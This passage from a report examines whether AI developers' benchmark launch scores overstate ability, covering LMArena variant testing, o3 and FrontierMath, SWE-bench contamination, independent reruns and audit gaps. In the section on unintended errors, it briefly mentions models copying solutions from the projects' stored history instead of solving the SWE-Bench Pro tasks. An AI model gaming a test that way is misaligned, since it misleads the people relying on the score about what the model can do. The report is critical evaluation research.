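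However, the note also separates luck from real differences between variants. If voters really do like some of a company's 27 variants more than others, the best one will keep most of its lead however many votes it receives. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. According to The Decoder, LMArena argued that fitting models to the preferences of millions of people is a good thing.

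That argument works only if voters prefer the better product, and Zuckerberg's experience suggests that they may not. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison thought that voters tended to prefer bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. He had long been suspicious of the leaderboard because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used most, ranked only 20th. Willison is one programmer, but his preference matches Zuckerberg's view of the same model. A company that picks its most popular variant may therefore be choosing it for how its answers are presented.

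LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for labs such as xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the suggestion that Cohere was shut out. LMArena also said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, so a company reading the old policy might not have known this was allowed.

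### Learning from the votes

Private testing also gives a company prompts to learn from, because a company that serves its own model to the Arena sees every prompt that visitors send it. Testing more variants brings in more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. Visitors also repeat one another's prompts, and 7.3 per cent of those that the researchers saw in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

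To measure what such data is worth, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, where OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether its answer was better than one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Arena data in the training mixture | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
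|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30 per cent | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70 per cent | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. LMArena replied that this result came from a different test, ArenaHard, which has a fixed set of questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate closely with the Arena's, at 98.6 per cent. But a test that generally ranks models correctly may still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on very similar prompts. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but it gives little indication of how many places a company could climb on the leaderboard. The flat MMLU scores are consistent with a narrow gain, although training on chat data would not be expected to improve a model's factual knowledge much.

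Another disagreement was largely about definitions. LMArena complained that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8 per cent, and said the true figure was 40.9. The paper's figure of 8.9 per cent covers only fully open-source models. It lists another 29.7 per cent for models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama, for a total of 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure.

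Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, while listing only 47 as retired. This can distort the rankings of the models that remain. For example, if visitors start asking more programming questions, a retired model that was good at programming keeps a score based on the old mix of prompts, and the models it was compared with are still rated partly on those old results.

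### Changes to the Arena's rules

LMArena said it published a score only for the model a company released, a policy meant to stop companies from reporting their best test result. This answer disappointed Willison, because a company could still test dozens of models, release the one that scored highest and keep the other scores private. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its maker had tried and the scores of those it did not release. Readers could then tell a company whose models all scored well from one that had found a single lucky or flattering version.

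LMArena's later changes dealt mostly with other problems. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. *Chatbot Arena Policy* confirmed that all providers could test multiple variants, and LMArena began a public list of retired models on 15 June 2025. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, with a published limit on how many variants a provider could test at a time, perhaps three, and permanent publication of every score.

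The rule most relevant to Llama 4 is in the policy that Arena (2026) last updated on 30 April. A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena also marks the score as preliminary at launch. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that the company must give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days. Meta would have broken these rules by advertising its score of 1417. A company could still try 27 variants and release the highest-scoring one unchanged.

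### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved roughly 25 per cent of them, while earlier models had solved about 2 per cent at most. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations had agreed to keep the partnership secret until o3 appeared, and that OpenAI's promise not to train the model on the problems was only verbal. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch had held back to check results.

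When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and obtained a score of about 10 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent OpenAI had reported. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful test setup or let the model compute for longer. It also noted that the scores came from different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's set and 290 in Epoch's. The different sets probably do not explain the whole gap. Ten per cent of 290 is 29 problems, while 25 per cent of 180 is 45. If the larger set included all of the smaller one, the released model solved at least 16 fewer of the original problems than OpenAI had reported.

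The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, said the released version was a different model, tuned for use in products. Like the people who downloaded Maverick, customers could not get the model that had earned the advertised score. The difference is that OpenAI had announced o3 months before releasing it, and companies often change a model in that time. Nothing suggests that OpenAI built the December version especially for FrontierMath.

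The funding, the secrecy and the access are established, but it is only a suspicion that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch's lower score does not confirm it, because extra computing and a different model could produce the same gap. A company that keeps a promise not to train on a test can still gain some advantage from seeing it. Singh and colleagues point out, about Arena data, that a company can use questions it has seen to decide what other training material to collect. No one has shown that OpenAI did this either.

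Good tests are expensive and AI companies are among the few organisations willing to pay for them, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Epoch took a sensible precaution by holding back some problems, and it published a result that embarrassed its funder. The secrecy is harder to defend, because readers of OpenAI's announcement in December 2024 had no reason to ask whether the company had seen the questions and could not have asked Epoch for a result on the held-back set.

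### Ties between model makers and test makers

Keeping a test's questions private protects it from contamination, but it makes the organisation that holds them more important. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines this problem, using Chatbot Arena and the data company Scale AI as examples of evaluators that hide some or all of their process. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers, and it also publishes leaderboards and helped create Humanity's Last Exam. In June 2025 Meta hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as part of a $14 billion deal, and put him in charge of a laboratory building Meta's most advanced models.

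This does not show that Scale AI favoured Meta in any test, but a rival that suspected favouritism would find it hard to check, because it could not inspect the private questions. The TPC's founders also had conflicts of interest, since they all sold the systems they were testing. But they competed with one another, and each could read the others' disclosure reports and complain.

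## How far do launch scores overstate ability, and what checks exist?

When outsiders rerun a company's test, they usually get a score within a few points of the published one, which is closer than the disputes over Grok 3 and Llama 4 might suggest. But a rerun only shows that the company reported its result correctly. The score can still overstate ability if the model saw the questions in training, or if passing the test is easier than doing the job.

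### Reruns of published scores

Epoch AI compared eight developers' scores with its own reruns on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each developer, it chose the best model for which it had a rerun:

| Model | Published score | Epoch's rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
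| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used an outside result that the company endorsed. The other seven scores average 1.1 points above Epoch's reruns. None of the eight differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Meta's score was also believable, although the company had advertised an Arena score from a different version of Maverick.

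The comparison would miss a small overstatement. Given Epoch's margins of error, a published score had to exceed the rerun by about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. GPQA Diamond is also one of the simplest benchmarks to run, with few settings for a company to exploit.

A broader comparison, *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), found a larger gap. The study, a project for the research fellowship programme SPAR, matched 194 pairs of developer and independent scores on 15 benchmarks. Developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher than independent ones (95 per cent confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

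The 5-point figure is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Donahue used a language model to judge whether two entries referred to the same model, test and setup, and an audit of the project listed 27 problems with its methods. SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project's methods page, shows two scores 0.2 points apart and calls that gap typical of the average, which contradicts the headline 5-point figure.

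Independent testers may also cause some of the gap. A newsletter published by Epoch AI describes tests of open models run through various hosting services. Some services cut answers short or rejected requests, and the testers marked the missing answers wrong. Scores also depend on the agent program. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, switching programs changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 per cent and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15 per cent. A company usually knows which setup suits its model, so it will tend to get a higher score than an outsider even if both are honest.

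Most scores have no second result to compare them with. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for *Evaluation Cards* and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of 181 groups. These figures don't show whether the companies' scores were higher.

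The choice of tests may mislead readers more than any single score. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published results that put its V4 model roughly level with the leading American models. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, ran benchmarks that it had fixed in advance, and V4 did worse on some that DeepSeek's report had not featured. Overall, V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's chart of the omitted benchmarks is also selective, because it shows those on which V4 lagged, and a US agency is not a neutral judge of a Chinese rival. But the eight-month estimate comes from CAISI's aggregate measure, so it does not depend on that chart alone.

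### SWE-bench Verified

Reruns can't detect contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer can give it to any tester. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a real bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

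OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix did not need, such as a function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

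These faults make scores too low. If no model could fairly solve any of the 82 tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6 per cent, only 2.7 points above the record of 80.9. This ceiling is approximate because OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and did not audit 362 other tasks.

Contamination pushes scores up. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report did not mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

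OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the original fix, down to the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix when given a snippet of the bug report. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed them.

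This is convincing evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI says that models trained on a task were more likely to solve it, but it does not estimate how many points this added to any model's score, so its conclusion that recent gains increasingly reflect exposure to the test is plausible but unmeasured. The evidence does not suggest cheating, because the tasks and their solutions are in public code that many companies use for training. Since this exposure affected models from three rival companies, the ranking may be more trustworthy than the scores.

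Even a clean score would not show how often a programmer could use the result. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, compared SWE-bench's automatic marking with the judgement of people who maintain such software, and found that they would have rejected many of the repairs that passed. More feedback or better prompting might fix the problem, so METR did not attribute it to a fundamental limit on the models' ability. But someone who takes a score of 60 per cent to mean that a model can repair 60 per cent of real faults will expect too much.

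### The Rosetta Stone test

OpenAI examined one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for signs of gaming across many. They assumed that each model has a single level of ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which are related by:

score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and a steeper slope means scores rise faster with ability. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which put all the models on one scale even if they had not been run on the same benchmarks.

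If labs tune models for the benchmarks they advertise, or report only flattering results, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as advertised if any of eight leading labs had ever published a result on it. To keep difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, nine of them advertised and ten not.

Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals two to three months of progress. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, this gap would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 53 per cent.

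The researchers then randomly divided the benchmarks into two groups many times. On average, about 22 per cent of the random divisions produced a gap at least as large, so they found no statistically significant evidence of gaming. But with only 19 benchmarks, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

The method could detect tuning that raised some models' scores on advertised benchmarks well above their other results. It would miss tuning that all labs did equally. If every model scored as if it were half a unit more capable on one benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall by half a unit and the models' estimated abilities would not change, because the formula depends only on the difference between C and D. A single inflated launch would also barely change the average. If one model in 100 looked one unit too capable, which is almost two years of progress, the average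 gap would grow by only 0.01.

The test also barely covers how companies present their results. Epoch AI ran three of the nine advertised benchmarks itself, with the same setup for every model, and took scores on the other six from outside sources, so the data would mostly exclude launch-chart practices such as majority voting or using an outdated score for a rival. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the result, paid for the study and employs two of its five authors. Still, models also did well on benchmarks that no leading lab had advertised, which is useful evidence that benchmark progress is not mostly an illusion.

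### Errors that nobody intended

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended another programming test, SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation after finding that roughly 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history instead of solving the tasks.

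FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which OpenAI and Epoch AI had reported very different scores for o3, also contained many errors. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced a new version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing 12. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. The old version had therefore understated what models could do, which is the opposite of what a marketer would want. Because the problems changed, o3's two scores can't be compared with scores on the new version.

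Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They took benchmarks from five recent model launches and from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 inspected the instructions, files and marking of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7 per cent of the tasks. The rate was 13.2 per cent in mathematics, 14.1 per cent in coding, and more than 40 per cent in medicine and safety.

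The auditing agent also makes mistakes. When checked against repairs that Terminal-Bench 2's developers had proposed independently, a version of it found 14 of 21 known faults. Of its 24 findings, 14 clearly matched a known fault, though some of the others were real faults that the developers had missed. The true share of faulty tasks could therefore be well above or below a quarter.

When Wang and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed places in the rankings. Part of that rise may have come from the auditor mistaking hard tasks for broken ones, since removing hard tasks would also raise the average. But marking errors can change a ranking. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a test that expected the answer "$5" and marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong.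 In another example, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second after researchers revised the faulty benchmarks.

### The case for benchmarks

Despite these faults, benchmarks are fairly informative when read together. Ho and colleagues compared their combined ability scores with METR's estimates of how long a task each model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. The combined score accounted for 85 per cent of the variation between models in METR's estimates, against a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified alone predicted the estimates worse than guessing the average. Because METR's estimates also come from set tasks, the agreement shows that different tests measure something in common, but it does not show that customers will benefit to the same degree.

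The errors are also weak evidence of bad faith. Wang and colleagues wrote that the faults they found were "not indictments of the teams who built them", and attributed them to the complexity of modern tests. Lambert (2026) argued in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know how to raise scores, at great expense, but know much less about building meaningful tests for the best models. OpenAI publicly withdrew its support for two benchmarks it had endorsed, and Epoch corrected its own best-known one, which they would have had little reason to do if they cared only about appearances.

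Some newer tests avoid several of these problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 mathematical problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The models had no published solutions to memorise, and each had the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five AI systems tested, solved two problems (3 per cent). High scores on such a test are hard to fake, but until models solve more of the problems, the test will do little to show which of two good models is better.

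### Who checks a launch score?

AI companies face no compulsory audit like the TPC's. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, and only eight included any third-party evaluation. In eight of the 40, the developers had rerun rival models under one setup, and in 22 they had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports.

Independent checks of the leading models usually arrive weeks or months after release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). By then most customers and journalists have seen the launch chart. ARC Prize published its scores for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, but a tester can do that only if the company provides the model early.

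The main checks differ in who pays for them and how easily a company can avoid them:

| Check | Who pays | Can a company refuse? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC audit | The vendor | Only by not publishing a TPC result | Before publication |
| Company's methods page | The company | Yes, it is voluntary | At launch or later |
| ARC Prize verification | A nonprofit foundation | It can withhold early access | At launch or later |
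| Artificial Analysis | A private firm | It can withhold early access | At launch or later |
| Epoch AI's reruns | Epoch AI, which also takes money from AI companies | It can withhold early access | Usually after launch |
| CAISI's evaluations | The US government | Not if anyone can download the model | After release, for DeepSeek V4 |
| Evaluation Cards | Researchers and their funders | Yes, it can leave fields blank | After publication |

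Once a model is on sale, a company can't easily stop outsiders from paying to test it. But testers may depend on the industry for money, as Epoch AI did for both FrontierMath and the Rosetta Stone study. The TPC's auditors also checked results that vendors paid to produce, so industry funding doesn't necessarily make a check worthless. But the check needs rules that the company paying for it can't change.

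Methods pages, such as those from Google and Meta, cover only what each company chooses to include. Evaluation Cards, the system Reuel and colleagues built, puts scores from many sources into a common format and shows which details are missing. In their database, 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. Where a company and an outsider had tested the same model, the company's entries contained none of these settings and the outsider's contained 16.6 per cent of them on average. Some companies may have published the settings in documents that the database did not capture. The system gives no grades and imposes no penalties, so it can't make companies fill the gaps it exposes.

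The TPC could insist on an audit because it controlled the benchmarks that vendors wanted to advertise. No single organisation controls the hundreds of tests that appear in AI launches. The maker of a popular test can set conditions for its own scores, as Arena has done, but a company that dislikes those conditions can leave the test out of its launch chart and choose another.
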